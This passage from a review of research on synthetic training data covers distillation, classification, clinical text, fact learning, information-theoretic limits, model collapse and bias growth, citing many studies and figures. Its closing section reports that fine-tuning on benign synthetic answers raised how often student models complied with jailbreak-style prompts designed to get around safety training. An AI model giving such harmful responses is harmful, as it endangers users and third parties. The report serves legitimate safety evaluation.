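Mistral and Llama did much better in mathematics and slightly better in code when trained on GPT-4o's solutions. Those solutions made little difference to Qwen, which scored about 90% in mathematics with any of the three training sets. Rewording alone produced a quarter to a half of the gain in mathematics and none of the gain in code.

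Ren and colleagues argue that a student model learns most easily from text that resembles its own output. They used this idea to predict, from 50 examples, which style of answer would suit each student and task. Students trained this way averaged 64.2% across all tasks, only 0.7 points more than students trained only on Claude's answers. A developer can probably skip the prediction step and use any strong model to write the answers.

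Even without a stronger teacher, a model can write solutions that are better training data than human ones. In *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), Google's PaLM 2 wrote 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. The researchers kept up to ten correct solutions per problem, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model to write the next round. This worked substantially better than training on the human solutions. Part of the advantage came from having several solutions per problem, but the generated solutions still worked better when both training sets had one solution for each of about 5,000 problems.

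The gains didn't last as long in code. Singh and colleagues used 2,342 introductory programming problems, with tests to check the programs, and a second round made the student worse. They suspect the student had overfitted to the small set of problems.

All these experiments paired real questions with synthetic answers. There is less evidence for replacing the questions as well, although on GSM8K, fine-tuning on 1,000 problems that BARE generated from three seed examples worked better than fine-tuning on 1,000 real ones.

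The kind of generated answer can matter more than the amount. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former competitors to write out their thinking in detail on 50 competition problems. They also collected solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and from an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on 256 harder competition problems.

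| Training data | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, with 20 of the reasoning model's solutions in the prompt | 5.4% |
| 50 human solutions (four successive versions) | 3.9% to 5.5% |
| 2,499 solutions by the ordinary model | 12.3% |
| 4,953 solutions by the ordinary model, from a prompt with examples | 11.5% |
| 20 solutions by the reasoning model | 17.1% |
| 50 solutions by the reasoning model | 19.3% |

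The human solutions did no better than few-shot prompting, even after the volunteers revised them to include false starts and simpler cases. Du and colleagues think this is because people usually write up a solution after finding it, whereas a reasoning model's text records the search itself. Having the ordinary model add checks and reflection to its own solutions didn't help either. The experiment also showed a limit for small students. Versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters did no better than an older, non-reasoning maths model after training on the same data.

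### When the real data consists of labels

Many datasets for classification or multiple-choice questions have a correct label but no worked answer. A language model can write the missing explanation. Ren and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o each question and its correct label, so almost all the synthetic answers ended with that label.

The results depended on whether the task required several steps. On DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic over a passage, explanations raised accuracy by 5 to 14 points compared with labels alone. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, they lowered it by 2 to 11 points. On MMLU-Pro law questions, Llama scored 33.2% after training on labels and at most 25.9% after training on any of the generated explanations. The other two student models showed little difference. The law questions have up to ten options and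 the test was small, but the result suggests that longer answers are not always better.

However, training on labels alone can leave a model worse at other tasks. After training on DROP's labels, Llama solved only 14% of GSM8K problems, compared with 78% after training on GPT-4o's explanations. It had probably learned to answer without working through the problem first. This doesn't matter if a model only sorts emails, but it does if it must also write the replies.

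### Classification in 11 languages

Real examples are especially scarce in languages with few speakers online. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* tests whether a large model is more useful as a classifier or as a writer of training data. The study included more than 30,000 training runs across 11 languages and four classification tasks: sentiment, topic, the intent behind a request to a voice assistant, and sarcasm (in English only).

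The researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 ten real examples in its prompt and had it write new ones for each label, then check whether each was acceptable. They collected 200 synthetic examples per label and used them to fine-tune XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual classifier. They also gave the examples to language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, either in the prompt or as training data.

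The baseline was the generator itself, classifying the test texts without examples. This table gives the average lead over it, in percentage points:

| Languages | Fine-tuned classifier | Small language model, examples in prompt | Small language model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu, Welsh | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| English, German | 5 to 6 | 9 | 11 |

A small classifier fine-tuned on synthetic data needed about 50 examples, on average, to outperform the model that generated them. In English and German, it needed 100 to 150 to do so consistently across 20 repetitions.

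The averages combine tasks with very different results. On intents, small fine-tuned classifiers were ahead of the generator after ten synthetic examples and eventually led by as much as 40 points in the languages with the least data. On topics, their lead was at most 5 points, and they had none in English and German. On sentiment, they never overtook the generator. In the low-resource languages they matched it only with all 400 synthetic examples, and in English and German they stayed about 5 points behind. Sentiment classification is a standard task that is common in large models' training data, so a developer can use the large model directly.

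The student may have beaten the model that wrote its training data because writing a Welsh request to set an alarm is easier than choosing the right label for one. The comparison also favours the student. The generator was given ten real examples when it wrote the data but none when it acted as the classifier, so it had less information about what the labels meant. Few-shot prompting with the same ten examples would have been a fairer baseline, and it might have removed much of the 40-point lead on intents. Still, a small classifier that only matches a 70-billion-parameter model is useful because it takes far less compute to run.

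Human-labelled data outperformed synthetic data beyond about 100 examples. Student models trained on synthetic data also failed more often, sometimes scoring below chance, and were more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. A developer who trains only once might therefore mistake an unlucky run for evidence that the data is useless.

### Writing text from a few real pairs

Text generation was one of the earliest tasks used to test synthetic data for small student models. In *Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Kaddour and Liu (2023) first fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter generator, GPT-NeoX, on the few real examples available. They then used it to generate new input-output pairs and trained a much smaller student, BART-Large, on the real and synthetic pairs together.

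The two tasks were SGD, which involved writing the next turn of a conversation with a virtual assistant, and WebNLG, which involved turning structured facts into sentences. Scores are ROUGE-L out of 100, and the synthetic dataset was always a tenth the size of the full real dataset.

| Task | Real examples | Real data only | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1,650 | 20.1 | 37.0 |
| SGD | 8,250 | 28.1 | 38.0 |
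| SGD | 16,500 | 30.4 | 40.2 |
| SGD | 165,000 (all) | 46.3 | not tested |
| WebNLG | 354 | 39.7 | 53.0 |
| WebNLG | 1,770 | 44.7 | 54.4 |
| WebNLG | 3,540 | 44.1 | 54.7 |
| WebNLG | 35,400 (all) | 55.8 | not tested |

Adding synthetic data helped most when real data was scarcest. With 354 real examples, WebNLG came within three points of the full real dataset.

Some of this gain probably came from longer training. The students made five passes over their data in batches of 32, so 354 examples gave a student only about 60 updates. Adding an equal number of synthetic examples doubled the updates and raised the score from 39.7 to 52.8. The next thousand or so did not raise it further. Several more passes over the 354 real examples might have produced part of this improvement, as happened with the veterinary notes in Brundage's study.

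SGD's score, by contrast, continued to rise, from 37.0 to 39.3, as the synthetic data grew from 10% to 30% of the real dataset's size. It had more left to gain because it was further from the score reached with full real data.

Kaddour and Liu also tested adding variety with unlabelled real inputs, such as unsorted emails, which many developers already have in large numbers. On RTE, where a model decides whether one text implies another, a student with 125 labelled examples reached 60.7%. Adding 2,000 fully synthetic pairs raised this to 66.8%, but adding 2,000 real inputs labelled by the generator raised it to 83.2%. All 2,500 human-labelled examples gave 86.6%. The classification students trained for up to 320 passes, so a lack of updates can't easily explain these results. Developers who have unlabelled real inputs should use them before generating new ones.

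### Is subjectivity the problem, or unfamiliarity?

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, suspected that synthetic data works worse on subjective tasks. They asked 54 crowdworkers to compare ten classification tasks in pairs and say which was more objective. GPT-3.5 then wrote 3,000 examples for each label, either without real examples or with a few in each prompt, drawn from a tenth of the real training data. The researchers compared small classifiers trained on equal amounts of real and synthetic data. These are the F1 scores for BERT, with the tasks ordered roughly from the most objective to the most subjective:

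| Task | Real data | Synthetic, no examples | Synthetic, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relations between entities | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Spam text messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Emotions in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
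| Sentiment in financial news | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Without real examples in the prompt, synthetic data trailed real data by 3 to 6 points on the four most objective tasks and by up to 41 on the rest. Adding real examples narrowed the gap on most tasks. For irony in tweets, synthetic data generated with examples beat real data by nine points, but real data also gave its lowest score on that task, so the task's labels may be noisy.

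Subjectivity doesn't fully explain the pattern. If people disagreed about which texts in the humour dataset were funny, no classifier could reach 97% on it. Its labels must follow some regularity that is present in the real examples but that GPT-3.5 didn't reproduce. The sarcasm dataset also has a regularity of this kind, because its sarcastic headlines come from *The Onion* and the others from *HuffPost*. A model trained on real headlines can learn to tell the two publications apart, whether or not it can recognise sarcasm.

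Li and colleagues also found that models trained on synthetic data did better on individual texts whose labels people agreed on. But ambiguous texts are harder for any classifier, so this doesn't settle when synthetic data can stand in for real data.

The survey research described earlier supports the same conclusion, since simulated answers could replace more people for questions about social opinions, which are thoroughly subjective, than for school mathematics. Predicting which mistakes pupils make requires knowledge of those pupils, which a model may lack even if it can solve the problems. The better question for a developer is therefore whether the generator can reproduce the distribution of real cases.

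A newer generator may also need fewer real examples. In the multilingual study, Llama 3 wrote sarcasm data from ten real examples, and student models trained on it scored within 4 points of those trained on human-labelled data. However, adding more human-labelled data hardly improved the students, so the test may have been too small to show that data's full value.

### Medical text

In medicine, the results so far are better for adding synthetic text to real records than for replacing them.

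Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had language models rephrase about a million notes from MIMIC, a large collection of American hospital records. The rephrased notes retained enough information for coarse predictions but lost details that matter for assigning ICD codes, the standard codes for diagnoses. Rephrasing each note in chunks preserved more detail but introduced more factual errors, because the model no longer saw the whole note. The most common errors came from misreading the clinical context. Adding the synthetic notes to real training data still helped with rare codes.

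The same synthetic notes failed as a replacement for real notes but helped when added to them. A rare code may have only a handful of real notes, and even a few imperfect rewordings can give the student model more examples of how such a note might be written.

Whether synthetic data helps can depend on which model generates it. *LLMCARE*, a system that screens for cognitive impairment using transcripts of people's speech, had an F1 score of 78.2 on validation data before augmentation. Adding synthetic transcripts from MedAlpaca, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, raised the score to 81.0, while adding transcripts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama lowered it to 77.2. The researchers credit MedAlpaca's medical training, which is plausible. But they compared five generators, and picking the best one by validation score makes the gain look larger than it would be on new patients.

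*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of models for clinical conversations and messages, reports that almost every study tests its synthetically trained model on more synthetic data. In several of the survey's case studies, small classifiers trained on synthetic data beat large models used without examples. These results are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on text from real patients, because a classifier that has learned the generator's style has an advantage on text from the same generator. The clearest exception is a classifier of medication questions. Its researchers tested it on questions from real patients and used synthetic data only to add examples of a rare class.

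*Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* describes a safer design for a project with far more synthetic notes than real ones. The researchers keep synthetic text out of the validation and test sets. They compare student models trained on the original notes, on notes with simple edits and back-translation, and on the full synthetic set. The second condition shows whether using a language model improves on methods that cost much less to run.

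### Teaching a model new facts

Some developers want a model to learn the contents of a few hundred documents. The documents contain all the information the model needs, so the difficulty is getting the model to retain it. The experiments below mostly use continued pretraining.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes about how they relate in that document, taking two or three at a time. A document with 50 such items has 1,225 pairs, so the method can produce many different texts from one source.

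The result was 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original length. These are the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| No training, with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.6% |

Training on synthetic text gave 80% of the gain from retrieval, in which the system searches the documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt. Combining the two worked best. Training on the original documents gave worse results than no training. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on such narrow text harms the model's general ability and shows it each fact in too few ways. Training on paraphrases improved results more slowly than training on EntiGraph's texts.

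In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose several study strategies for each document, such as making a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, and then write a text for each strategy. In one version, the model first predicted the questions it would be asked. They generated about 4 billion words with each method and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on them.

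| Training data | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Company filings (FinanceBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| None, with the right documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

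On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model matched a model given the right documents. However, it had probably been pretrained on these articles, so some of the training may have strengthened facts it had already learned weakly. On the company filings, the trained model remained far behind. Many of those questions require calculation or reasoning as well as recall, and answering them is easier when the document is provided.

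Tailoring the texts to the test made little difference, which helps developers who don't yet know what users will ask. *SPA* (2026), a later method for small collections, also works from the documents alone.

Han and colleagues used a mixture of generated questions and rewritten documents on the same 265 stories, and it also works on other collections. They tried it with two student models on 400 medical documents and 1,367 financial ones. Across the three collections, training on this mixture beat retrieval in five of the six combinations of model and collection. The exception was one model on the financial documents. The average relative lead was only 2.6%, but adding retrieval to the trained models raised it to 9.1%.

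The generated questions seem to help partly by teaching the student model how to recall facts in general. A student trained on rewritten versions of the stories answered questions about them better when it also trained on questions about the medical documents. Training on questions about the stories helped more.

Larger student models need less synthetic text to match retrieval. Han and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 102 times the original number of tokens, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times.

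Adding more documents can also weaken a model's recall of the original ones. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, recall of the original set fell sharply. They recovered it with a much higher learning rate and more ordinary pretraining text. Retrieval is easier for a company handbook that changes every month, because updating the handbook means replacing a file. Training on synthetic text makes more sense for a stable collection that people consult constantly, preferably in addition to retrieval.

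## Where does the added information come from, and what is lost when data is recycled?

A pipeline that turns 100 real emails into 10,000 synthetic ones collects no data from new customers. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, states that processing data cannot create new information about its source. However, the pipeline can still draw on information from sources other than the seed emails, and a student model can benefit from processing that adds no information in the technical sense.

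### The objection in exact form

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the target task, meaning which cases occur, how often, and which output is right for each. The data-processing inequality states that if a process makes Z from Y and uses no other information about X, then I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to synthetic data and add a term for any signal from outside the dataset. Splitting that signal into a generator G and an outside check V gives a limit for the synthetic data S made from a seed set D:

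I(X; S) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; G | D) + I(X; V | D, G).

The first term is the information about the task in the seeds. The second is the information the generator has about the task beyond the seeds, and the third is what the check adds to both. The limit does not include the number of generated examples. Random sampling doesn't raise it either, because the random numbers have nothing to do with the task.

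Suppose a company sends complaints about damaged parcels to one of four teams. No seed example shows which team, and the generator gives each team equal probability, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Even if the generator writes a thousand such complaints and assigns each to a team, the uncertainty is still 2 bits. One real example removes all of it, while an employee's answer on whether a single guess is right removes 0.81 bits on average.

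The limit is tightest when the generator was trained only on the seeds, because the second term is then zero. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) studies this case for physical measurements rather than text, and compares it to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution. It proves that the generated samples, however many there are, contain no more Fisher information (a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity) than the data that trained the generator.

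Even then, synthetic data can reduce errors. The same paper attributes any benefit to statistical bias, meaning a systematic tendency in one direction. A generator smooths out chance variation in a small sample, much as a fitted line smooths out scattered points, and the result may be closer to the truth.

### A pretrained generator knows more than the seeds

Language models are trained on far more text than any seed set contains, so the second term is usually large for familiar tasks. This is the simplest reply to the objection and explains why three seed examples were enough for school maths problems.

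Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, build a theory around this reply. In ordinary machine learning, data passes through a bottleneck that discards information. They call synthetic generation a "reverse bottleneck" because the generator adds information between the prompt and the dataset. Their bound on the gap between a student's error on the real task and its error on the training set has this form:

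gap ≤ C·(d₁ + d₂) + c·√(I/n).

Here d₁ is the distance between the real task's distribution and the generator's, d₂ is the distance between the generator's distribution and that of the finished dataset, and n is the number of synthetic examples. I is a limit on how much the trained parameters record about the dataset, and shrinks as the generator contributes more information. C and c depend on the loss function and the network.

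Generating more examples shrinks only the second part. It doesn't change d₁, just as it doesn't change the mismatch B in Jain and colleagues' model or the ceiling P∞ for a fixed source.

The theory is less informative about how much a particular generator adds. Gan and Liu define the gain as the entropy of the generator's output minus the part that the prompt accounts for. This measures the unpredictability that remains once the prompt is known, so a generator of gibberish would also score well, and only the distance terms would penalise it. The result is also an upper bound on error, and lowering that bound doesn't guarantee a better student.

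Gan and Liu tested the theory on simulated clusters of points instead of language models. The real task had K clusters that appeared in the seed data and J that did not. The generator covered all of these plus L irrelevant ones. They fitted one model to the seeds and another to the generator's samples, and compared each with the truth. The advantage of synthetic data grew with J and shrank as K or L increased. In terms of support emails, a generator helps most when it covers many relevant kinds of email that the seeds lack and few irrelevant ones.

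### What a check adds

Checking a generator's output adds information when the result depends on the task and the generator could not have predicted it. Running a program against tests and comparing a solution with a known answer both add information this way. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit, and it can carry that much only when the generator is right half the time. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the maximum is 0.29 bits.

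Li and colleagues describe sampling and checking as complementary. Sampling produces varied attempts of unknown quality, and checking selects among them. If a model solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts, it has an 81% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 32 attempts. Training on that solution makes success more likely next time. This is how PaLM 2 could improve by training on its own checked solutions, without a stronger teacher. But checking can only keep solutions that the model produces, so it doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

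The extra bits may also fail to matter to the student, as in the experiments where checking answers did not raise scores.

The kind of error the checker makes also matters. According to Li and colleagues, independent errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while a consistent bias accumulates. Randomly rejecting one correct answer in ten mainly wastes data, but rejecting every correct answer written in an informal style teaches the student model to avoid that style.

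### Computation can make information easier to learn

The third reply is that Shannon's measure may not be the right one, because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, who would see at once everything that follows from the data. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so writing them down adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it helps a student who would need a long time to find them.

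In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop a measure of information for learners with limited computing power. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level using only the rules and its own practice games. The rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so classical information theory implies that the trained network contains almost no information, which Finzi and colleagues consider clearly wrong.

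Their alternative, epiplexity, measures how much structure a learner with a given computing budget can extract from data. They look for the shortest description of the data that the budget allows and count only the part that describes the model, not the unpredictable remainder. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Random characters score low because the loss never falls much. Data with learnable patterns scores higher, and computation can raise the score by exposing patterns that were hard to detect.

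Worked solutions fit this account well. A maths problem already determines its solution, but writing out the steps lets the student model imitate them instead of having to discover them. This may also be why a student model learned so much from critiques of attempts at a single problem.

Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity doesn't measure usefulness for a particular task. Computation also can't recover an arbitrary fact that nobody supplied. For example, it can derive the consequences of a company's complaint rules, but not which team handles damaged parcels.

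### A hard test: rewriting a corpus without a stronger model

In most of the experiments so far, the generator was stronger than the student, so its own knowledge could explain the gains. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, removed nearly all of this advantage. Their study concerns pretraining, and it involves a single round of expansion:

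1. They fixed a seed corpus of 5 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. For each size of student, they pretrained a rewriter of the same size on one pass through this corpus.
3. They fine-tuned the rewriter on 4,000 examples, in which a stronger model, GLM-5.2, had rewritten 1,000 of the documents in four styles. These examples came to 7 million tokens, or 0.14% of the corpus.
4. The rewriter turned the corpus into mathematical expositions, lists of frequently asked questions, tables and tutorials, with fresh versions each time.
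5. They trained new models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of natural and rewritten text.

They measured the computing budget as W, the number of times the model could train on the seed corpus within it. Generating the rewrites counts towards the budget, so a mixture leaves less for training. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model at the largest budget, W = 24. The loss is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of test text, so lower is better.

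| Share of rewrites | Total training tokens | Passes over the natural text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 billion | 24 | 1.512 |
| 0.47 | 91 billion | 9.7 | 1.178 |
| 0.71 | 81 billion | 4.7 | about 1.165 |
| 1 | 72 billion | 0 | 1.264 |

The first row exaggerates the advantage of rewriting because the model had badly overfitted by the end of 24 passes. At its best saved checkpoint, the loss was 1.241. The figure for rewrites alone also comes from the comparison of best checkpoints. A mixture still has a loss about 6% lower than 1.241, and at all four model sizes, the best mixture beat the best run on natural text at any budget.

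For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 0.13 at W = 3 to 0.71 at W = 24. Roberts and colleagues model the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens, of which a share R are rewrites, from a seed corpus of T tokens:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T).

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| A/N^α | Loss from the model's limited size |
| B/D^β | Loss from limited training, with natural and rewritten tokens counted alike |
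| E(R) | Loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data |
| F(R, D, T) | Penalty for repeating the natural text |

The last term is P·(1 − R)^s·((1 − R)·D/T − 1), or zero if the natural text is not repeated. P and s are fitted constants, and (1 − R)·D/T is the number of passes over the natural text. Adding rewrites reduces the number of passes and, through the factor (1 − R)^s, the harm from each repetition. At a fixed share of rewrites, a larger budget means more repetition, so the best share rises with the budget.

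E(R) describes how well the mixture matches the test text:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ·log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)·R) − λₛ·log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)·R).

The formula divides the test text into a part λₙ that natural data covers better and a part λₛ that rewrites cover better. Rewrites cover the first part ρₙ times as densely as natural text does, and natural text covers the second ρₛ times as densely as rewrites do. A larger share of rewrites therefore raises the loss on the first part and lowers it on the second. With the invented values λₙ = 0.6, λₛ = 0.4, ρₙ = 0.4 and ρₛ = 0.3, E is lowest when 41% of the tokens are rewrites.

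The law worked well for planning. Roberts and colleagues fitted it to budgets up to W = 18, then used it to choose the share of rewrites for W = 21 and W = 24. The loss with those shares was at most 1.14% higher than with the best share they tested.

Question answering was an exception. On tests of school science, everyday situations and academic subjects, the 3-billion-parameter model did best without rewrites up to W = 6, with a lead of 0.014 bits per byte. The two middle sizes did best without rewrites up to W = 9, and the smallest model did so at every budget but one. On mathematics and code, the 3-billion-parameter model did best with mixtures at every budget. The difference may be because a small rewriter garbles facts but keeps the general form of an explanation, as happened with rephrased hospital notes. Natural text would then be the better source of facts until repetition had removed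 most of its value.

Some outside information entered through the 4,000 examples, the four prompts and the language models used to choose a version of the rewriter. A side experiment suggests that such information can matter. When the researchers gave the 1-billion-parameter rewriter a more elaborate post-training recipe, the student's loss fell in all 15 mixtures tested, by 0.046 on average. Two kinds of test text, one of them program code, accounted for 80% of the improvement. The main result still shows that rewriting can help when the rewriter contains very little information that the corpus lacks. The most likely reasons are that rewriting reduces repetition and puts the same content into forms that are easier to learn.

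In another set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues had plenty of natural text and used an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, as the rewriter. They trained a 22-billion-parameter student on a mix of natural text and 32% rewrites, with about a tenth of the computing used to train the rewriter. The student had a lower loss than the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text. A student that also learns from natural text can therefore outperform its rewriter.

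This doesn't mean a few hundred examples can sustain such a process alone. The rewriter learned to write from 5 billion tokens, and a model trained from scratch on 100 emails couldn't write a usable one. For a small seed set, nearly all the extra content has to come from the generator's pretraining or another outside source.

### Model collapse comes from repeated rounds

When models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear and errors build up. The best-known demonstration of this effect, called model collapse, is by Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024). Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued the same year that the damage is greatest when each new synthetic set replaces the real data, and that keeping the real data while synthetic data accumulates can prevent much of it.

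A toy model shows why. Suppose that a dataset has n examples of various kinds, and that a perfect imitator produces n new ones by drawing kinds at random in their current proportions. Measure diversity as the chance that two randomly drawn examples are of different kinds. If the new set replaces the old one, expected diversity falls by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round. A kind that disappears never comes back. If the new examples join all the earlier ones instead, the factor in round k is 1 − 1/(n(k + 1)²), which quickly approaches 1. With 100 examples, this much of the original diversity remains on average:

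| Rounds | Each set replaces the last | All sets accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.4% |

Replacement eventually destroys nearly all the diversity, while accumulation never loses as much as 1%.

The first row applies to a developer who expands a seed set once, and it shows almost no loss. But real generators imitate imperfectly. The instruction-tuned model that Karouzos and colleagues studied kept only a third of its base model's diversity, without any repeated rounds. In a single expansion, the generator's tendencies are a much greater danger than the gradual loss called "collapse". Keeping the real seeds in the training set helps against both, but it doesn't correct those tendencies.

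Newer work has looked at loops that include a check. Li and colleagues trained a judge model to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and decide whether a reply provided it, then repeatedly retrained the judge on its own verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round and eventually rejected almost all. Its comments seemed reasonable at every step, so nothing inside the loop revealed the drift. The researchers give no figures, but the case shows why a check has to stay fixed, or at least independent of the model it checks.

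A fixed check may still be wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated retraining of linear regression with an imperfect, possibly biased verifier, and distinguishes the early improvement from the long-run result. The distinction matters in practice because a consistently biased filter can help in the first round and then impose its bias more strongly in each later one.

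### Bias can grow before other problems appear

Average scores can hide losses for particular groups. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured gender bias over five rounds of training on synthetic biographies. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 real biographies divided equally among 28 professions. The training was continued pretraining, not fine-tuning on questions and answers.

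The model then wrote new biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography ("seeded") or by using three real biographies as examples ("few-shot"). Each round, training either continued from the previous round's model or restarted from the same initial model. A control model trained repeatedly on the real biographies.

To measure bias, the researchers had each model choose between two professions for a real biography, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they compared its accuracy for men and for women. The table gives the typical difference in percentage points (the root mean square over professions), which was 13.2 at the start. The last column gives accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and that accuracy was 42.1% at the start.

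| Training data | Gender gap after 1 round | After 4 rounds | MMLU after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies again | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Seeded, continuing | 15.8 | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| Few-shot, continuing | 16.4 | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| Seeded, restarting | 17.5 | 18.3 | 39.3% |
| Few-shot, restarting | 16.4 | 19.7 | 39.4% |

The gap grew by about 3 to 4 points in the first round in all four versions, while it shrank slightly with real data. This result therefore applies to a single expansion as well as to repeated rounds. Existing differences tended to widen. At the start, the model recognised male attorneys 20.5 points more often than female ones. In the seeded version that continued training, this difference rose to 39.9 points after one round and 49.0 after five. The difference for nurses, which favoured women, was 8.8 points at the start, 7.0 after one round and 42.8 after five.

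General knowledge fell almost as much in the control, which was trained repeatedly on real biographies, as in the seeded version, so narrow training seems to have caused most of that decline. The few-shot version that continued training was clearly worse, with an MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its gender gap had narrowed by then, probably because the model was getting worse at the task in general.

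Proskurina and colleagues also report that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell while bias grew. But they measured it on each round's own training data, so the drop may mean only that the synthetic biographies had become more predictable. A developer should measure perplexity on real text that the model hasn't trained on.

The size of the first-round effect is uncertain. The gap fluctuates widely for some professions, and one profession, fashion models, accounts for about half of the initial rise in the seeded version with restarts. The study also used only one dataset and one small model, and a large generator might behave differently. When a student model's decisions affect people, comparing its error rates between groups on real test examples is a simple precaution.

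### One generator or several?

If a generator's habits are the main risk in a single expansion, using several generators might dilute them. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this with one round of supervised fine-tuning. They took about 13,500 questions and requests from Dolly, a dataset with human-written answers, and replaced the answers with synthetic ones. One Llama 3.1 model wrote all the answers in the single-source version, while four models from different companies each wrote a quarter of them in the multi-source version. The fine-tuned models were Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

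The researchers then measured the students' perplexity on about 1,500 unseen human answers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. In this table, the single source is the student itself, and the four sources are the student and three other models of similar size.

| Source of the answers | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
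| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| The student itself | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Four models | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| People | 4.34 | 3.68 |

The smaller student became worse at predicting human text after training on its own answers, while the larger one stayed about the same. Training on four models' answers improved both, though human answers worked better. This agrees with the information limit, because a student's own unchecked answers add nothing new about how people write, whereas three quarters of the four models' answers came from models with different training.

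For the same reason, the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of outside knowledge. The 70B student's perplexity was 6.88 after training on answers from the 8B Llama and 5.71 after training on answers from the 405B Llama, so a much larger model from the same family barely helped. But the experiment didn't include a student trained on answers from only one model outside the Llama family. If one such model had worked as well as four models, the benefit would have come from using a different model rather than several. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that their comparison mixes source diversity with differences in style and alignment.

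A model can predict human text well without being useful. Human answers in Dolly averaged 79 tokens and synthetic ones 243, so part of the difference in perplexity may reflect length and style. The student models' answers were about equally varied in meaning, whatever the source of the data.

Fine-tuning had another cost that none of these measures captures. The training questions were ordinary ones, but the students became more willing to answer harmful requests. With prompts designed to get around safety training, a model acting as judge rated this share of responses as seriously harmful:

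| Source of the answers | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38% | 14% |
| One small model | 66% | 64% |
| Four small models | 59% | 40% |
| One large model | not tested | 30% |
| Four large models | not tested | 51% |
| People | 54% | 48% |
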